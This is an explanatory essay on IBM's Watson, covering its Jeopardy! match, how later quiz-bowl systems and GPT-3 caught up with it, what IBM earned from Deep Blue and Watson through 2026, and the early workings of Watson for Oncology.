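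But DeepQA learned the weights from the archive of 25,000 past clues with known answers, most of them in the same style as the ones Watson would face. To learn new weights for a different task, it needed another collection of questions with answers, as it had for TREC.

Most *Jeopardy!* clues concern facts about a particular person, place, work or thing, so the answer is usually a name or a short phrase. This made the titles of encyclopedia articles and the names in a passage good candidates. They would be much less useful for a question that needs an explanation or a series of steps.

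Watson's training and testing also assumed that each clue had one correct answer, though it could be written in several ways. The team could therefore label every candidate answer right or wrong and measure progress over thousands of clues. A right answer that Watson ranked second earned nothing, but Murdock and Tesauro pointed out that in other uses, a right answer anywhere in the top five or ten could be valuable if it came with evidence that convinced the user. They expected such evidence to be harder to measure because judging it is subjective.

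Watson's puzzle solvers and game strategy were its most specialised parts. The buzzing thresholds, the search for Daily Doubles and the betting relied on the show's rules and on models of how contestants played.

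## How far ahead was Watson, and when was it matched?

Other question-answering systems probably matched Watson between 2015 and 2020, four to nine years after it won. A narrower estimate is difficult because nobody else's machine competed on *Jeopardy!*. The size of Watson's lead in 2011 is also uncertain because IBM compared Watson mainly with older systems that its team had barely adapted to the game.

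### The match

Watson finished its match against Jennings and Rutter on 14 January 2011, according to Ferrucci, and the match aired from 14 to 16 February, according to Scientific American. Watson ended the first game with $35,734, against $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). By the newspaper's count, Watson was first to the buzzer 24 times out of 30 in the episode that completed that game.

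Watson's worst answer came in Final Jeopardy that night. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another named after a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports Ferrucci's explanation. Watson had only 14 percent confidence in Toronto and 11 percent in Chicago, so it would not have answered an ordinary clue, but in Final Jeopardy it had to. No rule limited its answers to American cities, because the team had found that such rules backfired. For example, when an early version kept failing to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", Ferrucci had the team restrict its answers to the usual twelve. Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

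The second game was closer. Jennings led Watson by $8,600 to $4,800 after the first round and by $15,000 to $6,273 at one point in the second, according to HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011). But he had to outscore Watson by almost $31,000 in that game to make up for the first one. He wrote in Slate that his only hope was the last Daily Double, which he had narrowed down to two squares. He picked the $1,200 clue, which was an ordinary one, and Watson then found the Daily Double behind the $1,600 clue. Watson's final total was $77,147, more than $50,000 ahead of Jennings.

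Practice games give a better idea of how reliably Watson could beat people. Tesauro and colleagues record that it won 47 of 73 games against typical contestants in 2009 and 2010 and came last in 11. It later won 39 of 55 games against former tournament finalists and semi-finalists and came last in 8. In 30 of those 39 wins, it was already too far ahead to be caught when Final Jeopardy began. Watson was therefore the favourite in the televised match, but far from certain to win.

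### Was it the buzzer?

A light comes on when the host finishes reading a *Jeopardy!* clue, and a player who buzzes before then is locked out for half a second. Jennings learned to anticipate the light from the rhythm of the host's voice. Watson waited for an electronic signal and then pressed a real button with a solenoid, an electromagnetic plunger, at almost exactly the same speed every time.

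Jennings wrote that in games between humans, the fastest thumb wins more often than the fastest brain, and that he could not beat Watson on speed. Another former contestant wrote in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion* that the match wasn't a fair fight, though she also found Watson "flabbergastingly good".

IBM's own figures mostly support Jennings. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players in the show's records try to answer 85.5 percent of clues and get 91.5 percent of those right, which is about 78 correct answers per 100 clues. In 2010, Watson would have got about 67 right even if it had answered all 100. Unless it improved a lot in the last few months before the match, Jennings and Rutter probably knew more of the answers than Watson did.

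A rough calculation suggests how much buzzer speed mattered. Suppose each player decides independently whether to buzz, with each human attempting 85.5 percent of clues and Watson attempting 70 percent. If Watson won 70 percent of buzzer races against both humans, as IBM estimated, and also won 70 percent against just one, it would get the first chance to answer on 49 percent of clues, and each human would get it on 25 percent. If all three were equally fast, Watson's share would drop to 27 percent and each human's would rise to 36 percent. Watson would then have trailed on ordinary clues and needed its betting and its search for Daily Doubles to make up the difference.

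Watson's speed on the buzzer helped only because it was already close to the champions in knowledge and could estimate its confidence before the host finished reading the clue. IBM's earlier system, PIQUANT, was wrong more often than right even when it was most confident, so buzzing faster would have lost it money.

For measuring IBM's lead over other teams, the dispute hardly matters. Any rival machine could have used a solenoid.

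### IBM's comparison with older systems

Besides PIQUANT, which had 13 percent accuracy, the IBM team tried OpenEphyra, an open-source program developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon. With the help of live web searches, OpenEphyra could answer 45 percent of the questions from one year's TREC competition, but it scored below 15 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues and couldn't identify which of its answers were likely to be right.

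By 2010 Watson was therefore more than 50 percentage points ahead of both older systems. But the team had spent three years fitting Watson to the game and at most a few weeks fitting the older systems to it. Ferrucci and colleagues limited that work because they didn't want the baselines to become big projects. The older systems also dated from about 2007, and rivals had three more years to improve before the match.

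IBM and Carnegie Mellon had designed the older systems for TREC questions, so those questions are a fairer test in one respect. On them, the adapted DeepQA led both older systems by at least 17 points in 2010, although it used some of their components. The best TREC system may have been closer to DeepQA.

Some of Watson's individual parts also led their fields. In their slides, Ferrucci and colleagues list leading scores on two standard tests, one of extracting relations from text and one of deciding whether one passage implies another. These are IBM's own claims, but other research groups used the same tests, so the scores are more informative than a comparison with a system IBM had set up itself.

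### What a search engine could do

A few weeks before the broadcast, the physicist Stephen Wolfram published a simple outside comparison in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* (2011). His company had built Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers from curated data, so he had a professional interest in showing the limits of IBM's approach. The company took a random sample of the roughly 200,000 clues that had aired and entered each one into several search engines. It excluded websites about *Jeopardy!* and checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the titles and snippets on the first page of results.

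Google's first page of results contained the answer for 69 percent of clues, Ask's for 68 percent and Bing's for 63 percent, according to destinyland's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Google Would Beat Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*. Wikipedia's search found the answer for 23 percent. Google also came first when Wolfram checked whether the answer appeared in the full document behind the top link, according to McGee in *If Google Played Jeopardy*.

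Google's 69 percent in Wolfram's test and Watson's 67 percent measure different things. The answer to one clue that Ferrucci's team used was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. A snippet listing Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea would count as a success in Wolfram's test, but a contestant would still have to pick North Korea. The New Atlantis cited the test while arguing that Watson was essentially a search engine with some basic language processing added.

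The closest equivalent of Google's 69 percent is the 85 percent of clues for which Watson's first search found the right answer, though its list of 250 candidates is more generous than one page of results. Watson still had to choose one candidate, give it in an acceptable form and estimate the chance that it was right. Even the form could be hard to get right. One of Wolfram's employees pointed out that Watson had once answered "Reinstate 2", apparently because it had copied the number of a dictionary definition along with the word.

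Wolfram also tried taking the title of the first search result as the answer. With the best search engines, this was correct about 20 percent of the time, which is the figure to compare with Watson's 67 percent.

| System | Accuracy when answering every clue |
|---|---|
| PIQUANT, barely adapted | 13% |
| OpenEphyra, barely adapted | below 15% |
| Title of the first search result, 2011 | about 20% |
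| Watson, 2010 | slightly above 67% |

The first-result rule did better than two research systems, although it had the whole web to search. This suggests that the research systems scored badly partly because their designers had built them for a different kind of question. A rival that had worked seriously on *Jeopardy!* for a year or two would surely have done much better than 20 percent, since IBM's own team passed 50 percent in less than two years.

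Search engine scores were also a poor guide to which clues to attempt. Ferrucci and colleagues built a baseline that searched text, took document titles as candidate answers and used the search engine's scores as confidence. Its precision hardly rose when it attempted fewer clues. A second baseline, which looked up answers in databases, had better confidence estimates when it recognised the names in a clue, but its precision fell quickly as it attempted more. Unlike either baseline, Watson combined the broad coverage of text with reliable confidence estimates.

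Watson was therefore about 50 points ahead of any other system that had been tried on *Jeopardy!* clues. Another good team could probably have built a system much closer to Watson by 2011, but none did.

### Why the date is uncertain

Question-answering researchers usually compare their systems by giving every team the same test data and agreeing on how to judge the answers. Language Log's *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day* calls these comparisons "bake-offs". IBM instead tested Watson on its own samples of past clues and then on television, so we can't use annual bake-off results to find the year in which another system beat it.

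A second machine would have needed the producers' cooperation as well as a good question-answering system. For IBM's practice games, the producers supplied their game-control software and complete games they had recorded but not yet aired. IBM built a replica of the studio, hired an actor as host and paid contestants $1,000 for each win. Few research groups could afford this, and the second machine to beat the champions would have attracted much less attention than the first.

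Later systems played other quizzes and took laboratory tests with similar questions. The results give approximate dates for when Watson was matched, but each quiz or test differed from Watson's task in some way.

### Quiz bowl, 2015 to 2017

Quiz bowl is a team competition played in American schools and universities. Its questions are several sentences long and start with obscure clues. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that begins with a character's eviction from the Bridge Inn and ends with Gregor Samsa turning into an insect. The answer is Franz Kafka. Players can interrupt at any word, so someone who recognises the Bridge Inn can answer before someone who needs the clue about the insect. A team that interrupts with a wrong answer loses points, and the other team gets to hear the rest of the question.

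These rules largely remove a machine's advantage in buzzer speed. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) argues that the *Jeopardy!* buzzer is a gimmick for television, while the quiz-bowl buzzer separates players by what they know. A machine can still react faster than a person, but that helps little if the person knew the answer two sentences earlier.

Researchers at the universities of Maryland and Colorado began showing a quiz-bowl system in public in 2015. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes its mixed record. In 2015 the system tied with a team of organisers at the national high-school championship, and a similar version later that year beat Ken Jennings at the University of Washington. The system lost 345–145 at the high-school championship in 2016, and a redesigned version won there 260–215 in 2017.

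The win over Jennings, who had also lost to Watson, is the earliest result that resembles Watson's. But it is weak evidence that the system was as good as Watson, because it was a single exhibition match in a different game, and the same line of systems lost heavily the next year.

Laboratory results confirm that these systems had serious gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues compared five models on questions reserved for testing. The best, a conventional text-search model, beat the neural networks and answered about 55 percent correctly after seeing the whole question, including the easy clues at the end. Every model answered less than 10 percent correctly from the first sentence alone. Almost 18 percent of the test questions had answers that never appeared in the training data, so the models could not get them right. In a 2017 exhibition, the system missed a question about the company that had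 lowered the cost of rocket launches, because SpaceX had become a likely answer only a few years before.

Watson had fewer problems with answers that had never been the answer to a training clue, because it could find them in its stored text.

### Studio Ousia's win

The Japanese company Studio Ousia got a much more convincing result in 2017 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its system beat a team of six quiz experts by 425 points to 200. The team included Raj Dhuwalia, a *Jeopardy!* champion, and David Farris, who had won three national titles. A high-school team had beaten an early version of the system in 2016.

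Studio Ousia was also well ahead of the other machines. It answered 85 percent of the competition's questions correctly, while the second-best system managed 67.5 percent and the third 60. In simulated matches under quiz-bowl rules, it beat the second-placed system 1,220 points to 60. A lead of 17.5 percentage points in accuracy can evidently produce a huge difference in score, because the better system usually answers first.

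The system used one neural network to predict the answer from the words and names in the question, and another to predict the answer's type. Conventional search models then compared the question with Wikipedia articles and earlier quiz questions. The system took the top few candidates from these sources and combined their scores with a method trained on past questions. It answered if the best candidate scored above 0.6, but never before the fifteenth word of the question.

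In Studio Ousia's own tests, its system answered 97 percent of questions correctly when given the full question and 56 percent when given only the first sentence. Rodriguez and colleagues' best model had scored 55 percent on full questions in the same game. Part of the difference arose because Studio Ousia left out any answer that appeared fewer than five times in its data, which removed many of the hardest ones. This is a good reason not to conclude that 97 percent, or even the 85 percent from the competition, beats Watson's 67 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. A quiz-bowl question also gives several separate chances to recognise the answer, while a *Jeopardy!* clue is usually a single sentence.

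Even so, Studio Ousia's system beat six experts by more than two to one in a game where reflexes count for little, so it was probably about as good at quizzes as Watson had been. Watson never played quiz bowl, so the two systems can only be compared through their human opponents. Jennings and Rutter were individually stronger than most of the people Studio Ousia's system faced, but six people together know more than any one of them.

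### Reading clues and answering from memory

Clues from *Jeopardy!* became a standard test for other researchers in 2017, when Dunn and colleagues released SearchQA, a dataset that pairs the clues with text from web searches. Developers could use it to train *neural readers*, networks that answer a question using a given set of passages. These networks start with a page of search results, where Wolfram's test stopped, and have to find the answer in it.

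A score on SearchQA still wouldn't show that a system could replace Watson. The dataset supplies the search results, while Watson had to find its own text without the internet. The usual scoring also rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones, so a system can score well even if it can't judge when not to answer.

By 2020, language models could answer many trivia questions using only what they had learned in training. OpenAI reported that year that its model GPT-3, after seeing some examples, had correctly answered about 71 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection from trivia websites. This is slightly higher than Watson's accuracy when it answered every clue, though *Jeopardy!* clues are often more indirect than ordinary trivia questions.

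How well a machine does against people also depends on what each side may use. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes a three-phase contest in which teams of up to eight trivia enthusiasts played against computer systems with different resources. When the computers had no size limit, the human teams could read web search snippets for the question. In effect, they looked for the answer in the kind of results page used in Wolfram's test.

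Later language models can almost certainly answer far more trivia questions than Watson could. Testing this on old *Jeopardy!* clues would require care, because fans have published the clues and answers online for years, and they may be in a model's training data. Clues that aired after a model's training ended would be the closest equivalent of IBM's unseen test clues.

A full comparison would also have to cover speed and the decision whether to answer. Watson answered within a few seconds, which a modern language model can easily do for short answers. Watson's ability to judge when to stay silent may have taken longer to match. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that the rise of deep learning seemed to have made reliable confidence estimates harder to get. In their tests, a quiz-bowl system that buzzed whenever its confidence passed a fixed level buzzed much too early, so they had to train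 a separate network to decide when to answer.

### How long did the lead last?

| Criterion | Date | System | Time after Watson's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win over Jennings at another quiz | 2015 | Maryland and Colorado's quiz-bowl system | 4 to 5 years |
| One-sided win over a team of quiz experts | 2017 | Studio Ousia's quiz-bowl system | 6 to 7 years |
| Similar accuracy on trivia, from memory alone | 2020 | GPT-3 | about 9 years |
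| Win over champions on *Jeopardy!* itself | none | none | not matched |

The best single estimate of Watson's lead is probably six to seven years. The 2015 win is too isolated to show that it had ended, and by 2020 language models could work without the stored text that Watson had needed.

Watson's lead could have been shorter if anyone had tried to match it. A team that started in early 2011 from the same point as IBM, and also took four years, would have been ready by early 2015, and it could have saved time by reading IBM's published account of the design. The quiz-bowl researchers had far fewer people than IBM and were working on a different game. Their dates therefore show when small groups reached roughly Watson's level as the technology improved, which may be years after a well-funded rival could have done it.

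### Did later systems improve DeepQA or replace it?

Like DeepQA, Studio Ousia's system generated candidate answers, scored them in several ways, learned how to combine the scores, and answered only when the combined score passed a threshold. It had far fewer parts, because two neural networks did much of what IBM had written dozens of separate programs to do. Conventional search was still important. Removing it lowered accuracy from 56 to 34 percent after a question's first sentence and from 97 to 89 percent on full questions.

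Yamada and colleagues list no IBM software among their components, so theirs was a new system with a plan similar to Watson's. That plan was older than Watson, and according to Wolfram, the idea of matching questions to documents and scoring the possible answers went back almost 50 years.

GPT-3 used little of that plan. It produced an answer one piece of text at a time from what it had learned in training, with no list of candidates and no programs for checking dates or grammar. Its developers hadn't built it for quizzes, but its accuracy on trivia was similar to Watson's.

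## What did IBM earn from the two victories?

Deep Blue earned IBM a great deal of publicity but almost no direct revenue. IBM tried much harder to build a business on Watson, with a goal of $10 billion a year in revenue within a decade. In the two and a half years after the *Jeopardy!* match, Watson brought in less than $100 million. By late 2026 IBM had a large AI business, but most of it was consulting, and some of it relied on other companies' models.

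### Deep Blue: publicity without a product

Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM valued the free publicity from the 1996 match at more than $250 million and from the 1997 rematch at $500 million. Newsweek put the rematch on its cover, and the match website had a million hits a day, according to a Business Standard article published soon afterwards. Staging the match cost IBM about $5 million, according to the same article. IBM also won the $700,000 first prize, which it kept for research.

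At that cost, the rematch paid for its staging if the publicity was worth even 1 percent of IBM's estimate. The $5 million leaves out years of salaries and chip design, but the team was very small. IBM's estimate is probably too high. Companies usually base such numbers on what the same amount of advertising would have cost, and nobody knows how many computers the coverage sold. Some of the coverage was about Kasparov's suspicion that people had helped the machine, and was probably worth less to IBM than advertising.

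IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after game 2 and by more than $10 over the whole match, reaching a new high. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, the publicity added billions of dollars to the company's value, and sales of supercomputers boomed. IBM valued the publicity at half a billion dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of billions. Investors may have taken the win as a sign of IBM's technical strength, but share prices also move with the market and other company news, so chess probably explains only part of the rise.

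IBM never sold a chess program. Ten years after the match, the home version of Deep Fritz cost $137.50 (Alterio, 2007, *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*). At that price, IBM would have had to sell about 3.6 million copies to take in $500 million. Even a very successful chess program would have been a minor product for a company of IBM's size, so IBM lost little money by giving up the chess lead.

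There is little evidence for the later uses in finance and drug development that IBM credits to Deep Blue. Deep Blue combined a supercomputer that IBM already sold with custom chips that had no use outside chess. Customers who bought the same supercomputer after the match against Kasparov did not get those chips.

Deep Blue's clearest link to a later IBM machine is Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a program that taught itself backgammon. He apparently helped tune Deep Blue's evaluation function. He later worked on Watson's betting and buzzing strategy.

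### IBM builds a business around Watson

In January 2014, almost three years after the broadcast, IBM set up a unit called the Watson Group. IBM promised to invest $1 billion and to increase the staff working on Watson four- or fivefold, to 2,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014). The investment included $100 million for startups that would build applications on Watson. Watson had few customers at the time, one of which was the insurance company WellPoint. Michael Rhodin, a senior vice president, would run the unit from downtown New York, according to CRN's *IBM Creates $1 Billion Watson Group*.

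The Wall Street Journal reported that Watson's sales were behind IBM's plans, citing a transcript of remarks that chief executive Virginia Rometty made to other IBM executives in October 2013. She wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years, but its total revenue so far was less than $100 million, according to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* Fierce Healthcare's *IBM's Watson slow to convert knowledge into dollars and cents* gives an intermediate target from the same story, $1 billion a year by 2018.

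IBM also began to use the name Watson for much more than the system that had played *Jeopardy!*. Rob High, the new unit's chief technology officer, said IBM would add image recognition, speech recognition and tools for displaying data, to make a Watson that could "hear, see, and talk". IBM soon offered separate services over the internet, such as software for building chatbots, and charged by the query. Its acquisitions included several health-data firms and The Weather Company, whose former chief executive, David Kenny, took over the Watson business. In 2015 IBM announced another $1 billion for a consulting group to speed up sales, according to Fortune (2015).

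By then a product could carry the name Watson and have little to do with DeepQA. MIT Technology Review's *Don't Blame Watson for IBM's Slide* (2016) repeats a suspicion that IBM was using the brand to make less remarkable technologies look more impressive. A customer who paid IBM for image recognition was not paying for its lead in question answering, though the fame of the *Jeopardy!* win may have helped sell the product. IBM did not publish revenue for everything called Watson, but that figure would probably overstate what IBM earned from that lead.

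### How much did Watson earn?

IBM did not publish what it earned from the two victories. At a February 2016 meeting, a financial analyst asked Rometty why she would not report Watson's results separately. She replied that competitors had kept such figures private for a decade and that IBM would "disclose eventually". Darrow (2016), in *IBM Vows Transparency on Financial Reporting, With One Big Exception*, also reports that Kenny said, without giving details, that Watson already made money.

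Toni Sacconaghi, an analyst at Bernstein Research, estimated that Watson had brought in less than $200 million in 2015. Sales would have had to grow at least fivefold to reach the $1 billion target by 2018. This was an outsider's estimate, but it fits the earlier figure from inside the company.

Watson's estimated sales in 2015 equaled only about a quarter of 1 percent of IBM's annual revenue, which was about $79 billion. Sales of $10 billion would have equaled about an eighth. The $79 billion is calculated from what IBM told investors in July 2017, that its "strategic imperatives" had brought in over $34 billion in twelve months, or 43 percent of the company's revenue.

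The strategic imperatives were analytics, cloud computing, security, mobile and social software. IBM described them as signposts rather than separate businesses, because it counted revenue from all its business lines towards them. If a bank signed one contract for a Watson service, space on IBM's cloud and consulting, IBM could reasonably count either the whole contract or only the fee for the Watson service as Watson revenue, and its published accounts would look the same.

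Another analyst, Katy Huberty of Morgan Stanley, expected Watson's effect to be clearest in a category of IBM's accounts called solutions software, where revenue was flat in 2015. The category also included older products, so growth at Watson could have offset a decline in their sales. But if Sacconaghi was even roughly right, Watson can't have added very much revenue.

### The Jefferies report

James Kisner and two colleagues at the investment bank Jefferies made the best-known criticism of Watson as a business in July 2017. They thought Watson was one of the most complete AI platforms on the market, but doubted that IBM would earn enough from it to justify what it had spent.

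*Why Jefferies Is Taking a Backseat on IBM* (Lange, 2017) gives a central estimate that Watson and the other sales it brought in would contribute 3 percent of IBM's expected earnings per share in 2019. That would barely cover the cost of the capital IBM had invested. The optimistic estimate was only 5 percent.

The size of that investment is as uncertain as the revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Wall Street analyst says IBM Watson is ‘outgunned’ in AI battle* (2017) puts it at more than $20 billion. Feldman (2017), in *Financial Analyst Takes Critical Look at IBM Watson*, traces that figure to $15 billion that IBM disclosed spending on "cognitive computing" from 2010 to 2015, plus another $5 billion for acquisitions such as The Weather Company. Watson's share of the $15 billion was unknown outside IBM, so $20 billion is too high for Watson alone, possibly by a lot.

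Kisner also argued that IBM was "outgunned" in hiring AI specialists, since Amazon was advertising ten times as many AI jobs. Feldman found this unconvincing because Google, which most people regarded as a leader in AI, was advertising fewer AI jobs than IBM. A company may have few vacancies because it has already hired the people it needs.

IBM responded that Watson was the world's leading AI platform for business. Its statement, reprinted in Morphy's *Is the IBM Watson Brand Unassailable?*, names the tax-preparation company H&R Block, General Motors and the French bank Crédit Mutuel as customers, along with 50 hospital systems. The list is evidence that large organizations used Watson. However, Jefferies had questioned whether Watson would pay for itself, and the statement gives no revenue or profit figures that would help settle this.

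Some critics went further and blamed Watson for IBM's decline. By then, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. MIT Technology Review had argued the year before that IBM would have been in serious trouble even if Watson had succeeded, because companies that rented computing from cloud providers had less need to buy IBM's servers and mainframes. That seems right, since Watson was too small to cause a decline on that scale, although IBM had plainly hoped Watson would help reverse it.

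### Why the lead did not carry over

Watson needed expensive work for every new customer. DeepQA had learned from past clues, and few companies had a comparable archive of questions and answers about their own business. MIT Technology Review reported in 2014 that training Watson for each new area took a lot of effort. Two years later Darrow wrote that customers wanted to buy a product but saw Watson as an integration project. Jefferies's contacts made the same complaint, and some balked at the consulting work needed to gather and prepare their data.

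Customers pay for consulting, and IBM has long made money from it. If Watson had saved a bank far more than it cost to set up, the bank would probably have accepted the cost. The high cost was a problem because the benefit was uncertain. The setup work also limited how fast sales could grow, since each new customer needed more IBM staff.

IBM could avoid this by selling standard services that customers set up themselves, but Feldman gives the price of these as only $0.0025 a query. At that rate, IBM would have needed 400 billion queries a year, or more than a billion a day, to bring in $1 billion. It could reach its targets only if customers of these services also bought a lot of consulting, software or cloud computing.

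IBM also promised more in its marketing than it could deliver. The company had promoted Watson in television advertisements and thousands of news articles before it had many paying customers, and executives mentioned the name more than 200 times in prepared remarks on earnings, by Jefferies' count. High defended the early start, saying that IBM needed real cases to improve the system. He had a point, since laboratory work on quiz clues would not have shown what a call centre needed. But IBM could have learned this from a few quiet trials, without telling the public that Watson would transform whole industries.

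It is hard to say how many sales IBM lost because of its marketing. Watson's fame surely brought in customers who would not otherwise have contacted IBM, and Jefferies still found the platform one of the best available after six years of publicity. Overselling can explain people's disappointment with Watson more easily than its low sales.

IBM's rivals had larger cloud businesses and more data. In October 2016 an analyst asked whether Watson would run on Amazon's cloud, and IBM's finance chief, Martin Schroeter, said no. Darrow (2016), in *IBM Watson Will Run On IBM and IBM Alone*, notes that VMware, another competitor of Amazon, had agreed only the week before to run its main software on Amazon's cloud. IBM presumably hoped that Watson would draw customers to its own cloud, but the policy also gave companies already on Amazon's cloud a good reason to use something other than Watson.

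Competition did push prices down. IBM cut the price of its chatbot service by 70 percent in October 2016, which Jefferies took as a sign that customers had many alternatives. But competition from the large cloud companies can't explain why Watson had sold so little by October 2013, when they offered few comparable services. Jefferies also thought Microsoft, Oracle and SAP might be more credible threats in the near term. Oracle and SAP, like IBM, were established suppliers of business software and did not have the consumer data of Google or Facebook.

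Neural networks then replaced most of the methods behind DeepQA. WRAL TechWire's *Big trouble ahead for IBM?* (2017) reported Jefferies' finding that companies exploring AI mostly wanted machine learning and deep learning to recognise speech and images. The Watson that won on *Jeopardy!* could not recognise either. Google, Microsoft and others were also giving away software for building neural networks, so a company could start without paying for IBM's platform.

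IBM could have switched to neural networks too, and it did offer speech and image services. Analysts at theCUBE Research were optimistic about IBM's later AI products but still thought it had taken nearly a decade to turn away from its original vision for Watson. No other system had clearly matched Watson at quizzes before about 2015, and by then IBM had spent four years trying to sell Watson, with little success. So IBM earned little even while it was ahead, and neural networks mainly explain why it could not recover later.

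The cost of adapting Watson is therefore probably the most important of these reasons, because it existed from the start. Watson's lead in answering short factual questions was worth less to businesses than IBM had assumed.

### Teece's theory of who profits

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution, customer support or related technology. This was his explanation for why imitators often make more money from an invention than the inventor does. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, lost the market to firms like General Electric, which were better able to train and support hospitals. IBM was one of Teece's examples of a successful follower. It entered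 the personal computer market late and did well, helped by its name and existing customer relationships.

Deep Blue fits the theory fairly well. Most of its methods were public, and other programs caught up within about six years. IBM gained publicity, which it could use because it already had supercomputers and a sales force to sell them. If Hsu had somehow built the same machine as a student at Carnegie Mellon, he would have become famous, but the university had no computers to sell.

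Someone applying Teece's argument in 2011 might well have expected Watson to succeed commercially. IBM had consultants, a trusted name and long relationships with most of the world's large companies, as it had when it entered the personal computer market.

A supporter of the theory could reply that these were the wrong assets, because selling AI services also took a popular cloud platform, a community of outside developers and ready-to-use data, and IBM was weak in all three. That may be true, but a missing asset is easy to find after a product has failed. The reply would be more convincing if people had agreed in 2011 on which assets would matter.

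The theory also assumes that someone can profit from the innovation. In Watson's first years, nobody seems to have made much money from open-domain question answering, and the companies that overtook IBM in AI mostly sold other products, built with other methods. Complementary assets therefore can't be the whole explanation. Watson would fit the theory as well as the CT scanner does if rivals with better assets had copied DeepQA and grown rich from it.

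### IBM's AI business in late 2026

In 2023 IBM reused the Watson name for watsonx, a family of tools that businesses use to build and run AI, including generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images. By then IBM had sold much of its health business and bought Red Hat, whose software lets customers run the same programs on different clouds, for more than $30 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that IBM expected Red Hat to complete its cloud offering.

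IBM began reporting the size of its generative AI "book of business" in late 2023. It grew from the low hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $12.5 billion by the end of 2025. IBM told investors that consulting made up more than $10.5 billion of this and software more than $2 billion.

IBM's *2025 Annual Report* defines the $12.5 billion as a running total of software sales, the annual value of new subscriptions, and signed consulting contracts, so it is not a revenue figure. A three-year consulting contract worth $30 million adds the full amount on the day of signing, although IBM earns the money as it does the work. Even with signings included, the total grew by an average of only $5 billion to $6 billion a year, whereas Rometty had wanted $10 billion a year in actual revenue from Watson by about 2023. IBM's total revenue in 2025 was $67.5 billion.

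IBM has also stopped publishing the figure, saying that AI is now part of everything it sells. For the third quarter of 2026, IBM (2026) reported revenue of $17.1 billion, up 5 percent, with $7.8 billion from software, $5.3 billion from consulting and $3.7 billion from infrastructure. The current chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in the announcement that clients were "now deploying Super Intelligence". Consulting, which had supplied most of the AI total, did not grow that quarter. IBM's AI revenue is now about as hard to isolate from its published results as Watson's was ten years earlier.

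IBM no longer claims to have the strongest AI system. It develops its own models, called Granite, and emphasises smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Its programming assistant, Bob, chooses between Granite and more powerful models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude. IBM also partners with OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, although in 2016 it refused to run Watson on Amazon's cloud.

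An executive at Clear Technologies, a Dallas reseller of IBM products, said his firm was having success with Bob but was "not doing much with watsonx", the new brand. Kovar (2026) reports in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* that Krishna had just listed Bob as part of watsonx. The executive's remark is only one reseller's view, but it suggests that customers may want a particular tool more than a platform with a famous name.

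Teece's argument explains this business better than it explained Watson's. IBM earns money from AI because it has consultants, owns software that companies already use, and sells the mainframes on which many of them keep their records. Its finance chief, James Kavanaugh, said in April 2026 that customers who used watsonx to work on their mainframe programs were increasing their mainframe use faster, according to TechCentral.ie. These customers may have been planning to use their mainframes more anyway, so watsonx may not have caused all of the increase.

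The arrangement leaves IBM dependent on model developers that could sell directly to the same customers. According to Millward's *IBM Q1 2026 Earnings*, Krishna's answer is that companies using AI on a large scale will need to connect it to data in their internal systems, and will buy more of IBM's software to do so. He estimates that 90 percent of business data is still outside the cloud.

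## Why did Watson not come to dominate medicine?

Cancer was the most prominent part of IBM's plans for Watson in medicine. Its main product, Watson for Oncology, recommended the treatments that doctors at one New York hospital would choose. Cancer specialists elsewhere often knew those treatments already or had local reasons to prefer others. Nobody has shown convincingly that patients did better because their doctors used it.

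### How Watson for Oncology worked

IBM worked with two American cancer hospitals at about the same time. It developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals around the world. It also tried to build a separate adviser with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, but that system never went into clinical use.

In September 2017, the medical news site STAT published a long investigation of Watson for Oncology. Scientific American also ran it, under the title *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM executives told STAT's reporters that they wanted every patient to get the best care, regardless of income or location. One IBM sales representative said the system could identify "even new approaches" to treating cancer.

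A hospital gave Watson a patient's details, either through a link to its electronic records or by typing them in. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also searched the medical literature for studies to show the doctor.

The colours came from the judgement of a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, not from the literature search. The doctors chose which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments suited each kind of patient, and IBM's engineers trained the system to reproduce those choices. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a knowledge base curated by experts, with language processing and limited machine learning. DeepQA had won on *Jeopardy!* by finding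 evidence in text and learning how to weigh it. Watson for Oncology searched text mainly to supply background reading, so IBM's lead in question answering had little to do with how good the advice was.

STAT's reporters watched three cancer doctors and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. The doctors worked through a series of patient scenarios, including one in which the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist doubted that any option should be recommended without evidence, but they had to choose anyway. The team planned to use real cases from the hospital to reinforce the training in later sessions.

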